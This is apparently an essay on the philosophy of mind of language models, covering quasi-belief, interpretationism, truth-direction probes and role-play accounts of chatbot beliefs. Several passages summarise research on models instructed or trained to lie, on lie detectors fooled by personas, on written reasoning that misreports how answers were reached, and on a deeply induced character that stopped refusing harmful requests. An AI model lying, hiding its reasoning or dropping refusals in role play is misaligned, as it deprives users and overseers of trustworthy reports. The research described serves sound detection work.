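Because the robot in this example has a map, attributing beliefs to it helps predict what it will do. If its owner moves the sofa, the robot may at first steer round the empty floor where the sofa used to be. An observer can predict this mistake by treating the robot as believing that the sofa is still there. A simpler robot that turned at random whenever it hit something could also clean a floor, but attributing to it a belief about the shape of the flat wouldn't help anyone predict its path.

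DeVita used a robot vacuum cleaner to argue that interpretationism attributes too much. Chalmers can accept the example because he attributes only a quasi-belief to the vacuum cleaner, but he must also accept that very little follows from having a quasi-belief or quasi-desire. If Claude quasi-desires to help its users, we can't conclude from this whether it has feelings or has more of a mind than the vacuum cleaner.

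Congdon finds the new terms useful but objects that they apply so easily that they leave open the interesting question of whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, which he thinks philosophers must eventually answer. He points out that one could say ELIZA, a very basic chatbot of the 1960s that turned many of its users' remarks back into questions, quasi-desired to know more about its users. The vocabulary thus puts ELIZA in the same class as a modern language model, although the difference between them does not feel to Congdon like a matter of degree.

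The vocabulary does distinguish ELIZA from a modern language model to some extent. If a user says that sound cannot cross a vacuum and then asks whether a floating astronaut could hear an explosion, attributing a quasi-belief about sound would usually help predict a modern model's reply but not ELIZA's. ELIZA would also have very few quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, while a modern model would presumably have an enormous number.

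Congdon could answer that a longer list is still only a difference of degree. If there is a difference in kind, it must lie in what produces the behaviour, which Chalmers deliberately leaves out of his definition. Congdon is therefore right that the proposal leaves the question open, but this limits its use without making it mistaken. Millière and Buckner describe an intense debate between people who credit language models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching, and both sides can use the word "quasi-belief" while they disagree.

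### The core of consistency

A language model's quasi-beliefs would concern almost everything people write about and might vary a great deal, unlike the robot's, which concern one floor and hardly vary. Chalmers considers the objection that language models lack even quasi-beliefs because their behaviour is too unstable, or too unlike a person's, to interpret usefully. He replies that "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip". On his view, a model has quasi-beliefs in domains where it is consistent and may lack them where it is not. He judges from experience with current models that the consistent core is fairly extensive.

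On this reply, a model may quasi-believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no quasi-belief about which of two obscure novels is better, if its preference depends on which title comes first. Similarly, a person who could only guess the time of high tide in a distant harbour still has beliefs about their own street.

On this reply, stability still matters. Chalmers's definition makes it easier to move from behaviour to an attribution, since nobody has to show that the behaviour comes from a mind, but the behaviour must still be orderly enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein face much the same problem with genuine beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for the pursuit of goals to be their best explanation. If the outputs turned out to be too erratic for that explanation, attributing quasi-beliefs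 and quasi-desires would not be justified either. In the journal version, published in July 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein still find the data inconclusive.

The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, because a researcher who looks for consistency after the fact will always find some. Suppose that she puts 1,000 yes-or-no questions to a program that tosses a coin for every answer, and asks each question three times. The chance that all three answers to a question agree is:

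2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

About 250 questions will therefore get the same answer every time. If she treats these as the consistent core and the other 750 as domains where quasi-beliefs are missing, she will be attributing about 250 quasi-beliefs to a coin.

She can avoid this by choosing the core first and then testing it with new questions. When she asks the 250 questions a fourth time, the coin will match its earlier answers only about half the time. She should also change the wording, in case the model is only reacting to a particular phrase.

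A test of this kind could refute a particular attribution by showing that the model's answers depend on details unrelated to the subject. It could also refute Chalmers's broader judgement if the surviving core was small and scattered. His reply gives no figure for how consistent a model must be, or over how many subjects, so a middling result would be open to dispute.

It is also unclear what counts as a domain. After the opposite-day script, Gemma 3 got most basic science questions wrong. If elementary science is one domain, the model looks consistent or inconsistent depending on whether the researcher includes conversations about opposite day. If each kind of conversation is a separate domain, the model may have a firm quasi-belief in one and the opposite quasi-belief in another. Chalmers ties the quasi-agent to the memory thread of a single conversation, so he need not expect quasi-beliefs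 to match across conversations. He would still need to explain a change of answer halfway through one conversation.

### What counts as an appropriate interpretation

Whether such a change is an inconsistency depends on the phrase in brackets in Chalmers's definition, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme". Any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. The word "appropriate" rules out the absurd ones, but the definition gives no criterion for identifying them.

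For instance, the "yes" on opposite day fits either a reversed quasi-belief or an unchanged one combined with a quasi-desire to play the game. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner representations can at least suppose that one of these interpretations misdescribes what is going on inside the model. Chalmers cannot appeal to the model's internals to settle a dispute about quasi-belief, because he defines it only in terms of behaviour.

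Interpretationism has the same gap, and turning interpretationism into a stipulation does not fill that gap. Chalmers remarked in the earlier paper that theories on which a state's use in the system determines what it represents often leave a lot undetermined.

This is often harmless. Anyone who watched a program that had learned to play an Atari game would say that it was trying to raise its score, and every sensible scheme would give the same interpretation. The disputed cases matter more here because they are largely the ones where a model's answers change. A researcher who reports a quasi-belief in such a case should say which conversations she counted and what evidence would have persuaded her that the model's aim had changed rather than its view of the facts.

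Congdon thinks the whole vocabulary is unhelpful because such reversals are so easy. He writes that telling a model to act as a villain inverts its quasi-beliefs at once, leaving "a hyper-contextual prediction" rather than a psychological state. He allows that some preferences persist across conversations, such as Claude models' support for animal welfare, but he considers them sparse.

Congdon's villain example shows less than he supposes, because an actor who plays a poisoner still knows that the bottle contains water. An interpreter can likewise say that the model's quasi-belief is unchanged and that it has a quasi-desire to play the part well. She needs evidence for this, such as accurate answers when the user steps outside the story. Without such evidence, Congdon's description is as good as hers.

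Congdon suggests saying that models "predict" and "steer", words he takes partly from a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because they sound less human than "believe" and "desire". However, describing how a system steers means saying which outcome it steers towards and what it predicts will get it there. "Steer" and "predict" are therefore used in much the same way as "quasi-desire" and "quasi-belief", and an instruction to play a villain would change a description in Congdon's terms just as much as one in Chalmers's.

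### What the prefix suggests

In everyday English, "quasi" often means that something only seems to be what it is called. A writer may start by saying that a model quasi-believes something, leaving open whether it really believes it, and later say that the model only quasi-believes it and doesn't really believe it. The later claim needs an argument that the definition of quasi-belief doesn't provide, for example that belief requires consciousness or a particular kind of inner state.

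Chalmers's use of "quasi-" leaves open whether a system also has real beliefs or agency. In the abstract of a lecture in May 2026, he says that language models are "at least quasi-agents", which allows them to be more than that. People have quasi-beliefs too. A woman who tells her neighbour that the shop shuts at six, and sets out in time to get there, is interpretable as believing that it shuts at six, and she also believes it.

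Some philosophers see no need for the prefix "quasi-". In a comment on the blog pauldfr, a philosopher who works with Harvey Lederman defends a view that the two call objective interpretationism. On this view, whether there are tectonic plates depends entirely on whether our best geological theory includes them, and it does include them because they help explain what geologists observe. Similarly, beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, even if the system has no structured internal representations. We should therefore no more call them "as if" beliefs than we call plates "as if" objects. The blog's author replied that geologists infer that plates are real causes, and was not yet sure that the same inference works for beliefs without inner representations.

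*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also defends using the ordinary words, but on different grounds. It argues that everyday practice gives a provisional reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as these terms carry no strong assumptions about what the states are, though it recommends more caution about consciousness. Someone who accepts this argument can say "belief" where Chalmers says "quasi-belief" and make the same predictions. The prefix is more useful among people who do not accept it, because they can continue the discussion without first agreeing on what belief is.

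Another worry is that the word encourages readers to assume that a model resembles a person in other ways too. A person who believes something can usually use that belief in many situations. If a model can do so in the most familiar ones, readers may assume that it can in the others, and not expect it to fail where no person would. On this view, researchers would do better to describe the model's behavior in each context separately than to rely on a common core.

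The difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it gives some support to the worry. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain that philosophers expect beliefs to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with practical needs. Suppose a user asks a model to build a budget on the assumption that sales will rise by 5 per cent a year. Every figure in the budget will fit the interpretation that the model believes the forecast. But if the user asks whether to bet on the forecast, the model may call it doubtful. In that case, a quasi-belief attributed from the budget alone would have misled the user.

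The budget is a reason to gather evidence from more contexts before attributing a quasi-belief, and Friedman and Duede recommend studying models this way. It is a weaker reason to stop using the term. Using a separate label for every context would avoid false extrapolation, but we could not use those labels to predict a model's behavior in unexamined contexts.

### State or description

Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as a fact about behaviour, including behaviour that hasn't happened yet, in the same way that a sugar lump in a dry cupboard is soluble because of what it would do in water. The word "soluble" does not describe the structure that makes the sugar dissolve. Something about a model's weights and context must likewise make it interpretable as believing that sound cannot cross a vacuum, but that could be a single stored representation or several separate habits that happen to produce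 consistent answers.

Attributing a quasi-belief to a model does more than summarize its past outputs, because later outputs can count against the attribution. Interpretationists will say that a quasi-belief is also a psychological state, since their theory requires nothing more for belief. Someone who thinks a belief must be an inner representation will say that a quasi-belief may only be the effect of such a representation, or of something else.

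The definition sets no minimum lifetime either, so the word alone doesn't tell anyone whether to expect the same quasi-belief in the next conversation.

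## The demand for an inner state that does the work of belief

Representationalists think that to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it as true and helps cause what the believer says and does. Successfully predicting a system's behavior doesn't show that it has such a state, since Block's machine full of stored conversations would be as predictable as a person without having one. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a forum post, urges similar caution about real models, which write much as competent speakers do but differ fundamentally from people in structure and function.

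### Fodor's inner sentences

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this view in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in inner symbols, which combine into something like sentences. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six has an inner sentence with that meaning, and it plays the role of a belief. If she wanted the shop to shut at six instead, the same sentence would play the role of a desire. The sentence must also have effects that make sense given its meaning. Sydney's inner sentence about beer in the fridge should combine with her desire for beer and lead her to go to the fridge.

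Dennett objected with the example of a chess program whose designer says it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps an opponent predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program corresponds to it, because the habit is a by-product of rules about other things. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that only thoughts that take part in reasoning need inner sentences, and that the program never reasons from a rule about its queen. Fodor's view must make a similar exception for people, since nobody stores a separate sentence for every number they believe is greater than the number of planets.

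A language model might deny that sound crosses a vacuum for the same kind of reason that the chess program moves its queen. Many weights could together produce the right answers without any internal state that represents the fact. An interpretationist would still say the model believes that sound doesn't cross a vacuum, but Fodor would not.

A more practical argument for looking inside comes from Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They accept that many theories of belief do not require inner representations, but they think that behaviour is poor evidence of what a language model believes. Economists can find out how strongly a person believes a claim by paying for forecasts. Suppose that the person announces a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief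 is q, she expects to receive:

q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²) = 1 − q + 2qx − x²

This is highest when x = q, so anyone who wants the money should announce what they really think. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can read and change any number inside the network and run it again, which they cannot do with a person. The complaint about behaviour has weakened now that models carry out long programming tasks in steps that anyone can inspect, but researchers still have the advantage of access to the network's internals.

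### Whether language models represent anything

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider several rival theories of representation and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. Much of their evidence concerns activations, the numbers that a network's units compute as it processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, these change with every token.

Their main example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the rules or described the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. According to informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire. The Othello model's activations carried enough information about the board for the researchers to tell whether each of the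 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

Fodor's causal condition also requires the state to have effects, because a state might carry information without affecting anything. When Li's team changed the activations that represented the colour of a square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so the model was using those activations to predict moves.

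Structural theories require the relations among inner states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map do. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was given examples that paired the names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes. It could then match blues to their codes, which suggests that it had some grasp of how the colours are related. This evidence is behavioural, but other researchers have measured the activations for colour words and found that they partly mirror the similarities people see. But structure alone cannot determine what a state represents, because different sets of things can have the same structure.

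According to teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its history. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it represents such objects because having it helped earlier toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to training, which keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter to the theory.

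The evidence on Fodor's remaining condition, that the states combine in recognisable reasoning, is more mixed. Some researchers think the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules. Other models have learned a fact in the form "A is B" and then failed to infer "B is A".

This is a good case that language models represent things, but a weaker case that they have beliefs. A street map also represents a city, and Goldstein and Levinstein grant that even a Roomba may meet some of the conditions to a lesser degree. A model could represent sound, vacuums and the relation between them while processing a claim it treats as false. To believe the claim, it would also need to mark it as true and use that mark in producing its answers.

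### How to look for a mark of truth

The usual tool for finding such a mark is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They build one in four steps:

1. They collect many short statements, some true and some false, whose truth nobody disputes. Friedman and Duede give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary".
2. They feed each statement to the language model and record the activations at one layer, which is one stage in the network's chain of calculations. This turns each statement into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, h.
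3. They fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here finds a list of weights w and a constant b. The aim is for the formula below to give a high probability for true statements and a low one for false statements.
4. They test the result on statements that they left out of the fitting.

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight. Suppose there were only two activations, and the fitting gave w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement with activations (2, 1) would score 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.82. One with activations (0.5, 1.5) would score −1.25, which gives a probability of 0.22. The weights w define a direction, and the probe assigns a higher probability of truth to statements that lie further along it. The probe never receives the words themselves. Herrmann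 and Levinstein compare using a probe to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a listener can judge a car's speed from the noise of its engine, but the car does not use the noise to set its speed. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this problem for the Othello model. Its activations might have held only a record of the moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could have learned the rules and computed the board from that record. A logistic regression is too simple to do much of this computation, but it can still detect information that the model does not use.

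A probe can also pick up somebody else's belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes logistic regressions on the activations of a model that takes in video and text. Many of them accurately predicted what the main character in a scene believed. But a model can represent a character's false belief without holding that belief itself.

Researchers therefore follow a successful probe with an intervention. They can push the activations along w while the model processes a false statement and see whether it then treats the statement as true. They should check more than one answer. Chalmers discusses a method that edits a network so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit changes more than a single phrase, since the model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it changes less than a new belief would change in a person, since the model does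 not name the Eiffel Tower when it has to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

### Four standards, and how the early probes failed

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They developed these standards after finding that earlier probes relied on only one standard and picked out the wrong thing.

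Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well, and readings that were often wrong could not do that. Lewis's principle of charity would suggest testing only whether the readings are reasonable given the training text. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this test because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe. They plan to look for false beliefs once a method works on true ones.

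In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false and reported impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, re-examined these probes using the original code and datasets. They noticed that the data included statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Including some other negated sentences in the training did not solve the problem.

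A probe that had learned which words usually go together would fail in this way. "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not", so the probe would label a statement and its negation the same way. If it classified 80 per cent of the plain statements correctly, it would classify only 20 per cent of their negations correctly, for an average of 50 per cent across the two sets. Levinstein and Herrmann did not show that this was the cause, but the example shows why high accuracy on a narrow set of statements can mislead.

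Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with one another. If the probe gives a high probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and a low one to "the dog is to the left of the cup", it is not measuring a belief about where the cup is. The same method should also work on combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Colin Burns and colleagues had used coherence to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. The basic idea was that a statement s and its negation should have probabilities that add up to one:

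P(s) + P(not s) = 1

This method works even for claims nobody can check, such as that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that it also handled negated sentences badly, and argued that coherence is too easy to satisfy. Negating s changes "Most Westerners believe that s" from true to false, much as it does s itself. A perfectly coherent probe might therefore measure popular opinion.

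Uniformity requires that the same representation, read in the same way, separate true statements from false ones across different subjects. A direction that did this for comparisons of numbers but not for statements about the locations of cities would fail this requirement. It might represent something about size that happens to match the truth in arithmetic.

The last standard, use, requires the representation to help determine the model's output. A probe that computed the Othello board from a record of the moves would fail this standard, however accurate it was.

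The negation results are mainly evidence against the probes, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that language models have no beliefs. A probe could fail to detect a model's beliefs even if the model had them.

### What later work has changed

More recent research suggests one reason the early probes failed. Friedman and Duede describe work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions in models' activations. One separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other also separates them but reverses when the statement contains a negation. In a simplified version, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction encodes t, and the other encodes t × n.

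On plain statements, n is always +1, so the two directions give the same reading. A probe trained only on plain statements cannot tell them apart and may add them together. It then reads:

t + (t × n)

This equals 2t for every plain statement, so the probe looks highly accurate. For every negated statement it equals zero, so the probe does no better than chance. Enough training on both kinds of statement should allow the probe to isolate t, but that doesn't explain why some extra training helped Azaria and Mitchell's probes so little.

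Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) test the four standards most directly, in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. In large models, their probes separated truth from falsehood well, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across topics. They conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories of belief, such as a minimal functionalism. Since Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, these results are a real advance on 2024, when the best-known probes had trouble with negation.

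Other recent work supports a narrower claim about what models keep track of in a text. Suppose someone downstairs listens to a person walking at random between three rooms, each with its own mix of creaks. After each creak, an ideal listener would update the probability that the walker is in each room. The walk and the creaks it produces form a hidden Markov model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives ordinary language models long sequences generated by such processes and uses simple probes to recover the ideal listener's probabilities from their activations. The paper also checks whether the models might be tracking only the probability of the next symbol, since different probabilities for the rooms can give the same prediction for the next creak but different predictions for later ones. However, each probe was fitted to a single sequence, so the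 results do not establish that the models encode these probabilities the same way across sequences.

Lie detection gives less encouraging results. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He also tested them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after using the models' written reasoning and other tasks to check that they held those beliefs. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, averaging 82 per cent accuracy across lies and truths, partly because the checks had favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. The other detectors may have been detecting signs of an instruction to lie, which the specially trained models did not need. Cooney concludes that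 current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Chalmers's log of attitudes

A probe for truth covers only one kind of attitude. Chalmers's larger aim, which he calls propositional interpretability, is to explain what an AI system is doing in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Finding the concepts that are active inside a model is not enough for this, because a model in which the concepts of killing and of humans are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters too, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

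Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which one system would record another system's attitudes over time. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log may be impossible, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could be limited to currently active attitudes, or to the most important ones. Ideally, it would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

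No existing method comes close to this. A standard probe must be trained separately for each proposition, on examples whose truth the researchers already know, and it works only for attitudes resembling belief. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". A different method splits a model's activations into millions of candidate features, many of which match recognisable concepts. But if the features for Australia and heat are both active, that does not show that the model represents Australia as hot. Models also write out their reasoning, which is already in sentences and may mention goals, but it often misreports how they reached an answer.

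Chalmers doesn't expect that we can read the meaning of activations from the activations alone. He distinguishes information, which concerns what normally causes a state, from use, which concerns what the state does, and notes that theories based on only one of these are widely thought to be incomplete. Telling whether a state is a belief or a goal requires finding out what it does.

Friedman and Duede go further, arguing that researchers cannot tell which attitude they have found, or even which property it concerns, without studying behaviour in many settings. A direction that seems to mark truth might instead mark what experts widely believe, because the two would match on almost any list of settled facts. Current probes are also too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, because a model that merely assumed a claim for a task might mark it in the same way.

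They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that whole-body signals were mainly communication and that prey affected a much smaller area of the body. By applying signals to small areas, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

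The example supports the claim that behaviour should guide the search. But the scientists still had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism, and Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires evidence about a model's output. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much behavioural evidence is needed. Changing one answer by altering the model's activations provides some evidence, but it cannot show whether a state represents truth or expert opinion, or whether it is belief or acceptance, unless the researcher chooses situations in which these alternatives would lead to different behaviour.

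### Uniformity across contexts

Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity as consistency across subjects, such as cities and numbers. For a belief to last, the same representation should also work across contexts, whatever the model has read or been asked to do beforehand.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona instructions. If all the false answers come from the conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant, a probe can do well by detecting which character is speaking, but when the instructions are the same for both, it has to track truth.

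These failures leave open whether the models contain a better representation of truth that the eight probes missed. To find out, a researcher would have to fit a probe in some contexts and then test it, unchanged, in others. Fitting it to every context would not be enough. Suppose that a model represents truth along a direction u in ordinary conversation and along an unrelated direction v when it plays a character. A probe that uses u + v could then detect truth in both contexts, even though the model has no common representation of it. The probe would probably fail in a third kind of context that it wasn't trained on.

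The same method can read a model's beliefs even as those beliefs change, just as a good thermometer works in summer and winter but gives different readings. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe's readings can reverse during a conversation. A reversal could mean either that the model's view has changed or that the probe no longer measures it. To help distinguish the two, researchers can test the probe on statements that the conversation gives no reason to reconsider. If the probe still reads those correctly, a reversal on other statements is better evidence of a changed belief.

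The representation also has to keep guiding the model's answers. Suppose pushing activations along the truth direction changes what a model says about sound in an ordinary conversation but makes no difference on opposite day. The model would still contain the information on opposite day, but something else would produce its answer. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a representation that doesn't stably guide behaviour across prompts can count as a belief. By Herrmann and Levinstein's graded standards, the representation would be less belief-like the more often it failed to guide the model's answers.

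## The role-play view, and the question of what holds the belief

If a model's representation of truth guides its answers in some contexts but not others, this may be because the model plays different parts. When an actor playing a doctor says that a patient has measles, the audience attributes this opinion to the doctor, not the actor. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, thinks the apparent beliefs of a simple chatbot likewise belong to a character.

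### Why Shanahan doubts that chatbots literally believe

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes the bare language model, which is the network and its weights, from the whole system that people talk to. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the bare model produces "Neil Armstrong" because those words are likely to come next in human text. It completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" by the same process. Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

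On its own, this comes close to the redescription fallacy, since a network that predicts words may also have learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. Shanahan's argument about the whole system is stronger. He thinks it is no category mistake to ask whether a complete chatbot has beliefs, but that a simple chatbot has none. People can check what they say by looking for themselves, consulting a book or arguing with someone who disagrees. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them in light of evidence from that world. When a user tells a simple chatbot that it is wrong, the chatbot has no way to find out whether the user is right.

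Shanahan (2024) argues in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that when such a chatbot names the Wimbledon champion, it is playing the part of a helpful assistant who believes the answer and has good reasons to. On this view, people can use ordinary psychological words to explain and predict the chatbot's output without taking those words literally.

Because sampling is partly random, Shanahan also prefers to say that the model plays every character consistent with the conversation so far, rather than one fixed character. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain and then asks for the name of his ship. After the same conversation, one run might produce "Albatross" and another "Kestrel". It would be odd to say that the captain already believed his ship was the Albatross. This variation matters less for the question about sound, because almost any character that fits an ordinary conversation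 would say that sound can't cross a vacuum.

### What tools and memory change

In 2022, Shanahan was cautious about attributing beliefs even to systems with some access to the world. A model that describes photographs might say "dog" because it has detected a kennel. He also discussed a robot in which a language model proposed useful actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which were possible. He thought the robot's use of language was too limited to settle whether it had beliefs. But he allowed that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that checked its claims about an image and then changed its weights to avoid the false ones.

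By 2024, he thought that models' ways of consulting the external world increasingly justified saying literally that they have beliefs. He said something similar about goals. When an assistant carries out a plan by sending emails, the emails are real, so there is little difference between playing the part and carrying out the plan. He did not extend this to needs and desires. He regarded a chatbot's claim that it wants to survive as mere role play, because the chatbot has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory. He thought that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might change this too.

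Many current systems meet much of his condition for belief. A programming agent may write that a test will pass, run the test, read the error message and then correct both its claim and the code. However, the correction usually enters the context without changing the weights. The same model will have no information about the failed test in its next conversation unless a stored note supplies it. So if the agent has a belief about the test, the weights alone cannot hold it.

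### Inferring an author's beliefs

Shanahan's account leaves open how a network that predicts words could keep a character's beliefs consistent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, proposes an answer. People with particular beliefs and aims wrote the training text, and each document is usually more consistent than the collection as a whole. A model can therefore predict a document better if it works out what kind of author probably wrote the beginning:

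P(next words | context) = Σ P(author | context) × P(next words | author)

The sum runs over the possible kinds of author. Andreas tested the idea with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 ten-statement documents. On average, a third of its authors believed the statements on list A, a third believed those on list B, and a third believed both lists, including any contradictions. He trained a small network on the documents without author labels.

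To see what the network had to learn, suppose that the lists are equally long and share no statements, and that a document begins with five statements from list A. No type-B author could have written it. A type-A author always writes such statements, while an author who believes both lists would produce five in a row with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The probability that the author is type A is therefore:

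1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33 ≈ 0.97

After only one statement, it would be 2/3. The apparent belief becomes firmer as the document grows, although nothing in the weights changes.

Of the documents the trained network generated, 31 per cent fitted a type-A author, 33 per cent fitted a type-B author, and the rest fitted only an author who believed both lists. A simple probe identified the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for type-A documents, the network produced type-A statements 89 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the network's inference about the author affected the text it generated.

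Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no beliefs about its toy world, since its training documents contradict one another. He draws the same conclusion about real models trained on text by people who disagree. In his view, beliefs belong only to the particular authors that a model represents in context.

This conclusion is more convincing for disputed subjects than for settled ones. If nearly all the authors in the training text deny that sound crosses a vacuum, the model will predict "no" whichever author it infers. We could then predict its answers just as well by attributing the belief to the weights. A chatbot's later training also makes one author, the Assistant, much more likely than the others, so its answers should vary less than those of Andreas's network.

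### Whether pretence needs a pretender

Pretending usually requires beliefs, as it does for a child playing opposite day. If a language model pretends in the same sense, the role-play view depends on the model having the kind of belief that the view was meant to do without.

Shanahan could reply that "role play" describes what the model produces and doesn't require someone playing the part. Andreas's network, for example, writes what a type-A author would write, and nobody would suggest that it secretly believes something else.

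The pretender may also be another character. On opposite day, the model could be playing the Assistant, and the Assistant could be playing the game. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), which compares the things in a language model that might count as a mind, cites some evidence for two such layers. In one experiment, models that convincingly played historical figures kept their representations of truth largely intact. In another, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. Only the assistant that refused seems to have been playing a character whose values differed from its own. Beckmann and Butlin therefore reserve "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, and call the shallower performances roles.

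Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that the user is the one pretending. On his view, a chatbot's words literally mean nothing, but people treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe, as children treat a doll as a baby. He reinterprets a story about the chatbot ELIZA, whose inventor was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. The inventor thought she was deluded, even though she had watched him write the program. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play and would rather not have a colleague watching.

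People can still learn about the world from make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is, although Italy is not a boot. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is likewise literally false, but a listener can learn from it when to arrive.

Mallory's account explains how we can rely on a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. He accepts that it does not cover someone who argues with a bot online thinking it is human, since that person is mistaken. The account also fits poorly with agents that work for hours while no user reads their output, because nobody is then engaging in make-believe. Even when someone is, the user does not control its content. If a chatbot says that sound can't cross a vacuum and later says that it can, the user has to imagine a character who contradicts itself, and make-believe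 does not explain why the answer changed.

### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character can have beliefs of its own. Their conclusion depends on Dennett's account of beliefs as real patterns, which they do not defend.

Keeling and Street start with a case where characters fail Dennett's test of successful prediction. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which people act out a shared story. Roberta plays a ruthless queen who hates interruptions, and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will say from her apparent beliefs and desires, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. The second explanation requires two minds instead of four, and it also covers the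 moments when someone breaks character to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street therefore deny that the queen has a mind.

They then ask whether something could stand behind a chatbot's character as Roberta stands behind the queen. They reject the language model as a candidate, partly because several copies of it, or even different models, may contribute to one conversation. They also cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that chatbot models behave much like base models when they are not producing dialogues between a user and the Assistant, which suggests that the model has no unified psychology apart from the Assistant's.

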